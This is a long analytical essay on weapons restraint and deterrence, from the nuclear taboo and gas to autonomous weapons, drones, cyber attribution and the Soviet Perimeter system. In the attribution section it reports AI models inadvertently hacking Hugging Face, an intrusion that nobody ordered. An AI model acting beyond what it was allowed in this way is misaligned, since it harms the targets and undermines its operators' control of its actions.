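Nuclear restraint developed in favourable circumstances. The line between use and non-use was easy to recognise, and Hiroshima had shown how horrifying the effects were. The United States could hold back in Korea and Vietnam because neither stalemate nor defeat there threatened its survival. So few governments had the weapons that a handful of decisions set a precedent. No government could have used a nuclear weapon in war without others finding out. This condition is separate from having a clear line, since governments can hide torture even though it has a legal definition.

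The cost of holding back and the visibility of violations work together. Suppose a government would gain *B* by breaking a limit, other states would notice with probability *d*, and their response would then cost it *L*. A government that weighs only these quantities keeps to the limit while

*B* < *d* × *L*

For a nuclear explosion, *d* is very close to 1. If *d* were only 0.1, the loss from the response would have to be more than ten times the gain. Moral conviction can restrain a government even when the inequality does not hold.

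All five conditions held at once during the Cold War, so the nuclear case alone cannot show which of them matter most. Other weapons provide a better test.

### Gas, submarines and blinding lasers

German troops released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and by 1918 gas had killed roughly 90,000 people and injured about a million more. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The main armies entered the Second World War with large stocks of chemical weapons but hardly used them against one another. Italy had gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China, in both cases against people who could not retaliate in kind. Nazi Germany used poison gas to murder millions of people in its camps.

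This pattern points to fear of retaliation. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts wrongly suspected the Allies had them too. Gas was also an awkward weapon because it depended on the wind, masks protected well against the older types, and an army that used it had to advance through contaminated ground. When Winston Churchill asked in July 1944 for a study of gas attacks on Germany, the British chiefs of staff advised against them on military grounds. Moral disapproval probably also helped. President Roosevelt said in 1943 that such weapons had been "outlawed by the general opinion of civilized mankind", and promised the United States would not use them first.

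The rule on submarines was equally clear and failed completely. A 1936 protocol, which Germany also accepted, barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until its passengers and crew were in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. To obey, a submarine had to surface, where a single deck gun could sink it and a radio call could bring warships. It also had no room for the people it was supposed to protect. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made obedience more dangerous. A German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning on 3 September 1939, against orders, and Germany abandoned the remaining limits over the following year. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had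 violated the protocol, but did not base his sentence on this because Britain and the United States had given similar orders.

Blinding lasers never reached general use. In 1995 states banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, through a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons such as incendiaries and booby traps. At the time, the United States was developing several laser systems, and a Chinese company was already offering one for sale. The ban has held well, but armies gave up very little, since they kept the lasers they valued most, for measuring distance and guiding bombs.

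All three rules were clear, and drowned passengers had caused outrage since the sinking of the *Lusitania* in 1915. The main difference was how much military advantage governments gave up by obeying. Obeying the submarine rule meant giving up most of the weapon's value in a war that governments thought they might lose, while armies could fight without gas or blinding lasers. The threat of retaliation in kind also discouraged the use of gas, but it did little to protect merchant crews once both sides had decided to sink ships on sight. Gas also shows that restraint can form after a weapon has been used heavily.

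### Four uses of AI against the five conditions

| Condition | Weapons that attack people without human approval | AI target recommendation with human sign-off | AI-run cyberattack | AI authority over nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear line | Partly | No | Only for certain targets | Yes |
| Horrifying effect | Partly | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Tolerable cost of abstaining | Less and less | No | Only for certain targets | Yes, for most governments |
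| Few holders | No | No | No | Yes |
| Visible violations | Sometimes | No | The damage, but often not the attacker | No |

Target recommendation meets none of the conditions. Software can highlight vehicles on a map, rank them, propose one to strike and suggest a weapon, and no step is an obvious place to stop. The damage from a strike does not show whether software recommended the target, and outsiders still do not know how far AI was to blame for the Minab school strike. Giving up the software would also be hard for armed forces that now rely on it to do the work of hundreds of analysts. Human sign-off makes the practice easier to defend because an officer remains formally responsible. Governments could still adopt rules for themselves, such as a minimum time for reviewing each target, but a rival could not verify whether they followed them.

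In an AI-run cyberattack, software chooses and carries out the steps of an intrusion without waiting for an operator. States routinely break into one another's networks, so there is no record of non-use to protect. The victim may see the damage without knowing who caused it, let alone whether a person or a program chose each step. Criminals can use the same tools. A limit based on the target, such as one protecting hospitals or nuclear command systems, would be more practical. It would apply equally to human hackers, so whether an attack used AI would hardly matter.

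The prospects for restraint are mixed for weapons that attack people without human approval. "No machine may choose to kill a person" is a simple rule of the kind Schelling thought enemies could recognise, but it is not always clear what would break it. A soldier who sends a drone to attack anyone in a particular trench has approved an attack, but not on any identified person. Many people find the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill repugnant, yet the wounds look the same as those from a piloted drone. Armies that abstain give up more as jamming cuts more pilots off from their drones. They would give up less under a ban limited to attacks on people, which would let them use autonomy against radars, missiles and perhaps empty vehicles. Captured drones such as the Russian V2U can reveal violations, but this takes time and an intact drone. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors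 rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, and that AI has no equivalent.

AI authority over nuclear launch is the best candidate for similar restraint. People already fear the result, only nine governments could delegate the decision, and "a human decides" is an easy rule to state. Most of these governments would give up little by following it, because a country whose forces can survive an attack does not have to reply within seconds. The United States and China have already said publicly that humans should keep control of the decision. The serious weakness is that outsiders cannot inspect a country's launch system, so *d* is close to zero and the threat of a response adds almost nothing. The rule would therefore depend mainly on *B* being small. A small *B* is plausible for leaders who want to keep the decision for themselves, but less so for a government that expects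 a surprise attack to kill its leaders.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have devoted most of their effort to autonomous weapons. The CCW's members began discussing them in 2014. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 states can block an agreement. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an "instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, produced a draft known as the rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries declared themselves ready to negotiate on that basis in September 2025, and more than 70 had done so a year later. On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 states had reached consensus in the expert group, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous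 weapons* (2026).

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions are not binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first resolution had the support of 164 states (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2024). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reports committee votes of 161 to 3 in 2024, with 13 abstentions (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*), and 156 to 5 in 2025, with 8 abstentions (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Support rose to 163 states in October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). When the full Assembly voted in December 2024, 166 states were in favour, 3 were against and 15 abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The United States supported the resolution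 in 2023 and 2024 but opposed it in 2025.

These majorities did not produce a treaty mandate at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

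After talks that ran through the final night, the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), says that the mandate avoids the word "negotiate" and that Russia insisted on removing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", as quoted in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press,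 2026).

Supporters of a treaty argue first that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain. Both are difficult for a commander who does not know what the weapon will strike, which is often the case according to ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. The Red Cross therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their operators cannot predict. It also wants to ban those that target people, however accurate they are. One of its experts said in Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) that weapons of this second kind reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". The Red Cross would restrict other autonomous weapons. In the 2025 resolution,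 states added concerns about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of such weapons to armed groups.

Russia replies that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and that any discussion must balance humanitarian concerns against defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms. In a 2018 paper for the talks, it argued that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties by making strikes more accurate. That could well be true of some weapons, such as one that attacks only radars. But greater accuracy does not address the objection to machines that target people, which would apply even if they made no mistakes.

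Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons agree that existing law applies, but they want specific rules because general duties leave too much to each armed force's own judgement. The ban on blinding lasers supports their argument, because the United States and Russia accepted it even though governments already had a general duty to avoid unnecessary suffering. However, those lasers were easy to give up, which suggests that military value is a bigger obstacle to a treaty than legal doctrine.

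The majority could write a treaty without the objectors. Rauf says some states are increasingly prepared to do so if the CCW stays blocked, and compares the idea to the Oslo Process, the Norwegian-led talks that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. Lithuania left it in 2025, and the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland have withdrawn from the similar landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could help stigmatise them, but these withdrawals show how quickly governments reconsider when they expect to need a weapon.

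### What the public thinks

Campaigners often cite opinion polls, partly because treaties on the laws of war refer to "the dictates of the public conscience". In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos, working for Stop Killer Robots, found that 62 per cent of people across 28 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons, while 21 per cent supported it. Most opponents said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line. In a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, Charli Carpenter found that 55 per cent were opposed and 26 per cent were in favour.

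These polls did not specify a particular war or enemy. In two survey experiments with Americans published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz tested how people respond when they have a reason to want the weapons. Participants were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. In a later experiment, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka varied how often an autonomous drone made mistakes compared with one under human control. Americans were much more accepting of the autonomous drone when it made fewer mistakes. Concern about who would be responsible for mistakes made little difference.

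Opposition to autonomous weapons therefore resembles the aversion to nuclear weapons that Press, Sagan and Valentino measured, which is real but can be weakened by a military argument. It may be weaker in practice, because the conditions that reduce it are common in war. In Ukraine, each side knows that the other is developing autonomous drones, and each can claim that its own will save soldiers. However, these experiments measured immediate reactions to a technology that few participants had thought much about, and the precedent of not using nuclear weapons took nearly two decades to become a reason for restraint in its own right.

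### Restraint when AI is already in use

Armed forces already use AI every day, so restraint could not cover the whole technology, but it could apply to particular functions, such as choosing a human target or ordering a nuclear launch. Nuclear restraint has never covered the whole technology either. Governments run nuclear power stations and send nuclear-powered submarines to war, and nobody regards either as breaking the record of non-use since 1945. Similarly, armies that are barred from blinding people with lasers still use lasers to aim.

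The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, proposed such a limit in August 2026. In a joint statement quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, they said the world was close to crossing a "moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Some weapons may already have crossed it. Activists told the Associated Press in November that drones that can strike on their own had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet widespread. A few early violations need not destroy the limit, since armies that had used gas on a massive scale largely withheld it from one another a generation later.

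The function itself is harder to keep distinct with military AI than with nuclear technology, because human approval can gradually lose its meaning, while a reactor cannot gradually turn into an explosion over a city. On the first day of the Iran war, US forces hit a target about every 86 seconds on average. Many officers shared that work, so the figure does not measure how long anyone spent on a single target. But if the pace keeps rising, an army could still require a human decision for every strike while leaving each officer only enough time to agree with the machine.

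## Deterrence by retaliation and what it requires

The superpowers did not have to rely on each other's scruples, because each expected a devastating reply to any nuclear attack. In the notation used earlier, retaliation deters an attack when

*s* × *G* < *r* × *C*

Deterrence by retaliation requires the attacker's expected gain to be smaller than the probability of retaliation times the damage it would cause. These are all the attacker's own estimates, so a weapon the attacker doesn't know about has no deterrent effect.

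To meet this condition, a defender needs forces that the attacker knows about and that can survive an attack. The defender must also be able to identify the attacker and cause damage that no defence could reduce to a tolerable level. A weakness in any of these lowers the right-hand side. If the defender could identify the attacker only half the time, *r* could not exceed 50 per cent, and an attack that was certain to succeed would be worthwhile unless the damage was more than twice the gain. The defender's leaders must also be willing to retaliate, so some strategists looked for ways to commit to retaliation in advance.

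### What survives a first strike

In the 1950s many commentators believed that a few hydrogen bombs would deter anyone. The journalist Richard Rovere imagined a Soviet Union with 10,000 warheads facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, and concluded that attacking would still appeal only to "an insane adventurer". The RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought Rovere had assumed the bombers would reach their targets. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) put the chance of one of them surviving a Soviet attack at about one in a million, even if each had its own base and a very strong shelter.

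A retaliatory force has to clear all six of the hurdles Wohlstetter listed. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive an enemy attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences and destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a country has 400 warheads. An attack leaves 20 per cent of them intact, 80 per cent of the survivors work, and 75 per cent of those get through the enemy's defences:

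400 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 48

If only 10 per cent survive, 24 still arrive. The attacker would have to destroy 399 of the 400 to bring the expected number arriving below one. The table also includes a larger force, the about 2,200 weapons that American forces kept on alert in 1967.

| Warheads before the attack | Share that survives | Survivors | Survivors that work | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
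| 400 | 20% | 80 | 64 | 48 |
| 400 | 10% | 40 | 32 | 24 |
| 2,200 | 20% | 440 | 352 | 264 |
| 2,200 | 10% | 220 | 176 | 132 |

The percentages are only illustrative, and multiplying them hides the danger that a single fault can disable many weapons at once. In the 1960s American engineers discovered that a corroding safety device would probably have stopped many of the warheads on Polaris submarine missiles from exploding. The command system is the most obvious shared weakness, since surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* therefore treats protected command centres and communications as part of the deterrent.

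### How much damage is enough

In the 1960s Robert McNamara's Pentagon tried to quantify unacceptable damage, and settled on the destruction of 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. McNamara (1967), in the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, used the term "assured destruction" for a second-strike capability, and insisted that this capability had to be both real and believable.

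According to the State Department, analysts in McNamara's department estimated that 100 delivered one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Doubling the number to 200 raised those figures only to 21 and 72 per cent, because the first 100 would already have destroyed the most valuable targets. The larger force in the table would meet the standard if 20 per cent of it survived. If only 10 per cent survived, it would kill somewhat fewer people than the standard required but still destroy more than half of industry.

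The 48 warheads from the smaller force would not meet the standard, but they might well deter an attack. McGeorge Bundy wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities as a "catastrophic blunder". China seems to have reasoned similarly, since for decades it had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States.

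McNamara used his percentages partly to limit the arsenal. The strategist William Kaufmann recalled McNamara repeatedly asking, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* calls the resulting assumptions arbitrary. Arms Control Wonk (2011) notes that McNamara had first set the standard higher, at 25 to 30 per cent of the population and two-thirds of industry. It also quotes Bundy's judgement that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would accept that number, when the Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000.

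Deterrence could work without an exact standard because the damage an attacker risked was so much larger than the possible gain. If the damage was a hundred times the gain, an attacker who believed *r* was 5 per cent when it was really 50 could still decide not to attack. Missile defences also made little difference. McNamara's analysts expected enormous numbers of deaths in a nuclear exchange whether the United States defended 52 cities, 25 or none.

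Wohlstetter warned against taking too much comfort from uncertainty. The attacker chooses when to strike and may know far more than the defender about how the attack will go. In the mid-1950s American bombers spent only about 4 per cent of their time in the air, so a well-timed surprise attack might have caught nearly all of them on the ground. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* calls a vulnerable bomber force "an urgent invitation" to attack. Large errors became tolerable only once both sides had forces, above all submarines, that no single surprise attack could destroy.

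### Drones as punishment and as denial

Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and that one built on AI will follow. They want the United States and its allies to start a new Manhattan Project for military AI, including targeting software and drone swarms. Palantir would profit from this, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits. Nuclear threats have never prevented smaller wars, and a state that could reliably defeat an invasion might prevent some of them.

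Drones offer the best support for this view because they can deter by denial. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, described a plan to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded, to gain time for other forces to arrive. Ukraine has shown that something similar can work. Using missiles and explosive sea drones but hardly any warships, it drove most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of the western Black Sea and resumed exporting grain by sea. People steered most of those sea drones remotely, but AI could make such a defence cheaper to run and harder to jam. Drones are also easy to disperse among many warehouses, so a first strike would probably miss many of them. A threat to sink an invasion fleet is credible because, unlike a nuclear strike, sinking the fleet would not invite the destruction of the defender's own cities.

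Denial leaves much less room for error than retaliation does. Suppose an attacker would lose as much from a failed invasion as it would gain from a successful one. Denial then works only if the attacker puts the chance of success below 50 per cent. A general who estimates 60 per cent when the true figure is 40 will attack, although the same error would hardly matter to someone expecting nuclear retaliation. Attackers can also choose aims that avoid the defender's strengths. In October 1973 Egypt attacked Israel despite Israel's superior air force, but planned to seize only a strip of land across the Suez Canal, within range of its own anti-aircraft missiles.

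Drones are a weak means of punishment. A long-range drone of the Shahed type, which Russia uses against Ukraine, commonly carries about 50 kilograms of explosive. The Hiroshima bomb released the energy of roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT, so matching it would take about 300,000 such drones. This overstates the bomb's advantage, because many small, well-aimed charges waste less energy than one huge explosion. But a drone campaign lasts for months, which gives the target time to shoot drones down, repair the damage and move what it values. Russia fired tens of thousands of long-range drones at Ukraine in 2025, and Ukraine kept fighting. Iran also kept fighting after the American air campaign of 2026.

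Swarms designed to kill people could do far more harm. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of drone warfare, has argued that large armed swarms are weapons of mass destruction because they could kill so many people and nobody could reliably make them spare civilians. To deter rivals with such a swarm, a state would have to convince them that it could get thousands of drones into a defended city, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

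### Identifying the attacker

Infrared satellites detect a ballistic missile launch within about a minute, and radar then tracks the missile's course. A missile from a submarine would be harder to trace, but only a few countries could have fired it. Throughout the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to launch a large attack anonymously.

Drones can make it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. In September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit the Abqaiq oil plant in Saudi Arabia and briefly cut the country's oil output by about half. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied it. Investigators had wreckage to examine, but neither government struck Iran militarily in response. Other reasons for caution may have mattered more than doubt about who was responsible, though a disputed origin makes it easier not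 to respond.

Cyberattacks are usually harder to trace because intruders work through other people's computers and can copy another group's methods. Investigators still identify many of the intruders. The US government took less than a month to blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. A slow investigation can still support deterrence if the attacker expects it to succeed. Confidently blaming the wrong country is more dangerous because it could start a conflict with that country.

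AI agents could also carry out an attack that nobody ordered. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in July OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. If the victim had been a foreign ministry, its investigators might have traced the intrusion to an American company and wrongly concluded that the US government had ordered it. The threat of retaliation cannot deter an act that no person chose. At most, it gives the owners of such systems a stronger reason to contain them.

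### Revealing or concealing a capability

Unlike a tank, a cyber weapon may stop working once a rival learns about it, because it usually depends on a flaw that the rival can then repair. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call weapons with this weakness clandestine capabilities and describe the dilemma these weapons create. If a state hides the capability, it deters nobody. If the state merely announces the capability, its rival may suspect a bluff. A demonstration would convince the rival but could also show it what to repair.

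American efforts to track Soviet missile submarines illustrate the choice between hiding a military capability and revealing it. In the 1960s the United States could follow many of these submarines and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy officer, gave the secret away. The Soviet Union then built longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay in protected waters near home. By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to find them, and this time admirals discussed it openly in Congress. They had concluded that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if the Soviets knew they needed them.

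In International Security's podcast interview *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long draws two tests from such cases. A state can reveal a capability if it has other ways of doing the same job and the rival would need a long time to fix the weakness, but will guard it closely if neither is true. By these tests, most software flaws are poor deterrents, because a repair may take only a few lines of code. Long adds that revealing a capability during a crisis may gain the state little, because the rival can back down, fix the weaknesses it has learned about and return to the dispute two years later.

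Partial disclosure sometimes avoids the dilemma. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding it false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, more generally recommends showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. This is harder with software, because investigators can often trace the effect to its cause. After security researchers found Stuxnet, a computer worm that had wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, they worked out which flaws it used, and Microsoft and other companies fixed them.

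A state can test a nuclear weapon without making the weapon less effective. When China exploded its first atomic bomb in October 1964, it used up one device and proved that it could build others. Foreign scientists analysed the fallout and learned a good deal about the design, but nothing they learned could stop the next bomb from exploding. Nuclear-armed states keep some things secret, such as the positions of their submarines, but the threat remains believable because a rival only has to know that the submarines are at sea.

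AI could make cyber threats more durable. If a state's models kept finding new software flaws, the state could reveal one and still have plenty left, much as a nuclear power can spare one bomb for a test. Its rivals would fear its ability to find flaws rather than any particular flaw. But defenders can use similar models to search their own software, so the state would have to stay ahead of them to maintain its supply. A state also loses access to a rival's networks over time, because updates and replaced equipment close old routes. If a tenth of an intruder's remaining routes disappeared every month, only about 28 per cent would be left after a year, and the intruder might not know which ones.

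### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

A recent announcement shows how people react to a powerful capability they cannot check. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, and two other US cyber offices announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

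Anthropic and OpenAI followed with a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat.

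The public therefore could not judge how serious the weaknesses were. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption. Online, people speculated that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from exposure. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) attributed the speculation to the lack of details, since outsiders could not tell whether the findings broke any algorithm or only weakened it.

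The companies were trying to help defenders and threatened nobody, but a government hoping to deter rivals with such a discovery would face the same difficulty. Its rivals might dismiss the claim or imagine something much worse. The claim alone would also prompt people to replace the older algorithms, which they can do without knowing what is wrong with them. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. In Green and Long's account, an unproven announcement at least keeps the capability intact. Here even an unproven announcement would eventually make the capability useless, though replacing cryptography across a whole economy takes years.

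A codebreaking capability can sometimes be proved. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a new attack on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected systems in use, so publication revealed nothing of military value. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) points out that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme, whereas experts would have to examine the AES result much more carefully. A state that had completely broken a signature scheme could prove it without sharing code, by forging a signature for a key that its rival had chosen, but the rival would still learn which algorithm to abandon.

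### A lead in general AI

A lead in general AI is even harder to use as a deterrent. A government can show that its model solves difficult mathematical problems, but a rival would learn little from this about whether the model could disable the rival's air defences. Testing the model against those defences would be an attack, and might reveal to the rival the flaws it exploited. Letting the rival examine the model would give away part of the lead.

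The lead might also be short. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses within "recent months", and warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. A threat that rests on a six-month lead is of little use against a rival that can wait a year. It is unclear how much of the lead would survive an attack. A government can hide copies of a model on a few storage drives, but running it at scale takes large data centres, which cannot be hidden or moved like submarines. They are also the natural targets for a rival that prefers sabotage to waiting.

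The leading state could instead use its AI to design better missiles, sensors and drones, and build them in large numbers before others caught up. Rivals could watch these weapons in exercises and count at least some of them, and the weapons would still work after the state lost its lead in AI.

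## Automated retaliation and the credibility of threats

A secure second strike makes a nuclear attack suicidal for the attacker, but also makes many nuclear threats hard to believe. The United States promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary, but by the 1960s, keeping that promise could have led to Soviet nuclear strikes on American cities. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked whether Washington would "trade New York for Paris", as Schwartz and Horowitz recall. Even a threat to avenge an attack on one's own country has this weakness, since retaliation would kill millions of people after it was too late to save anyone. Still, few attackers would risk their own country's destruction on the chance that the survivors would not retaliate.

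Threats are harder to believe when the stakes are smaller or the aim is to seize something. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that nuclear weapons help a state do more than defend itself. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the loss of territory. India fought back and recovered most of the ground.

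### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's solution was for a leader to threaten to do something that might start a war by accident, rather than threaten to choose war. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". If two mountain climbers are roped together, neither can plausibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But if one moves close to the edge, where a foot might slip, the other may give in. This use of shared danger is called brinkmanship.

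Suppose a government loses *Y* by yielding, *W* if there is a war, and nothing if its opponent gives way. If it stands firm, it expects war with probability *p*. A government that weighs only these quantities stands firm while

*p* × *W* < *Y*, or *p* < *Y* / *W*

If a state would lose 10 units by yielding and 1,000 by going to war, it should stand firm only while it thinks the chance of war is below 1 per cent. Above that, it should yield, even if war is still very unlikely.

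Automation could push the believed chance past this point. Say the government thinks there is a 0.5 per cent chance that an enemy leader would carry out a nuclear threat. It stands firm, because its expected loss is only 5. The leader then announces that a computer will launch the missiles automatically. If the government gives this claim a 5 per cent chance of being true, and thinks a real system would certainly launch, its estimate becomes

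0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.055

The expected loss is now about 55, and the government should yield to a claim it considers almost certainly false.

The result depends heavily on the stakes. If abandoning an ally means a loss of 100 rather than 10, the threshold is 10 per cent and the government should still stand firm. The country making the threat also runs a risk. If it stands to gain 10 and would lose 1,000 in a war, a system that launches by mistake in one crisis in a hundred cancels the gain, even if the rival always yields.

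### How the Soviet Perimeter system worked

The Soviet Union built something close to a doomsday machine to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. American planners also feared such an attack. According to Blair (2014), secret US studies concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the national leadership and cut off its launch orders. Successive presidents therefore gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch. Soviet leaders rejected that solution, which clashed with their centralised political system, and automated part of the process instead.

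The system's official name was Perimeter, and some people called it Dead Hand. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, dates its entry into service to 1985 and draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped to build it. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, adds details from other Soviet designers and operators. Together they describe five steps:

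1. In a crisis, the military high command switches the system on by sending a special radio station part of the code that unlocks the missiles. Until then the system is mostly dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. If the sensors register an explosion, the system tests its communication links to the General Staff. If the links still work and nothing more happens for a while, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down, because leaders who could order retaliation are presumably alive.
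4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If the people in the bunker launch, command rockets take off and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles during a flight of about 30 minutes. Local crews do not have to do anything.

The Soviet Union rehearsed the procedure on 13 November 1984. The radio station sent an order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket took off and relayed the order by radio to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which launched toward a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, but they looked like an ordinary test.

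A human officer stayed in the system, but witnesses disagree about how much the officer had to decide. Blair describes a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while everything else ran automatically. Yarynich stressed that the people in the bunker could launch but did not have to, and said the high command had rejected several earlier designs that needed no human at all. Viktor Surikov, one of the designers, gave a similar account in a 1993 interview for a Pentagon contractor, published in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. His team had designed sensors that would launch the command rockets automatically, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected the idea, and it "was never realized".

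*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that other former officials told the same interviewers that the Soviet Union did deploy the automatic trigger, for use only in crises. Surikov's version seems more likely, because a designer has little reason to make up a story that his own work was rejected. If an officer did have the final say, retaliation was not certain. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would have done in the bunker, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

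### Why a secret doomsday machine cannot deter

A doomsday machine cannot deter an attacker who does not know it exists. Stanley Kubrick joked about this in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has switched on a doomsday machine but not yet announced it. The real Soviet Union never announced Perimeter. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson he had never heard of it, and the Soviet Union's chief arms negotiator said the same.

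One reason for the secrecy was fear that the United States would learn to disable the system, the same dilemma Green and Long describe for cyber weapons. Another, which Yarynich and a former Soviet space official, Alexander Zheleznyakov, gave Thompson, was that Perimeter was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. After the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosions. With Perimeter, a leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that someone would retaliate if the attack was real.

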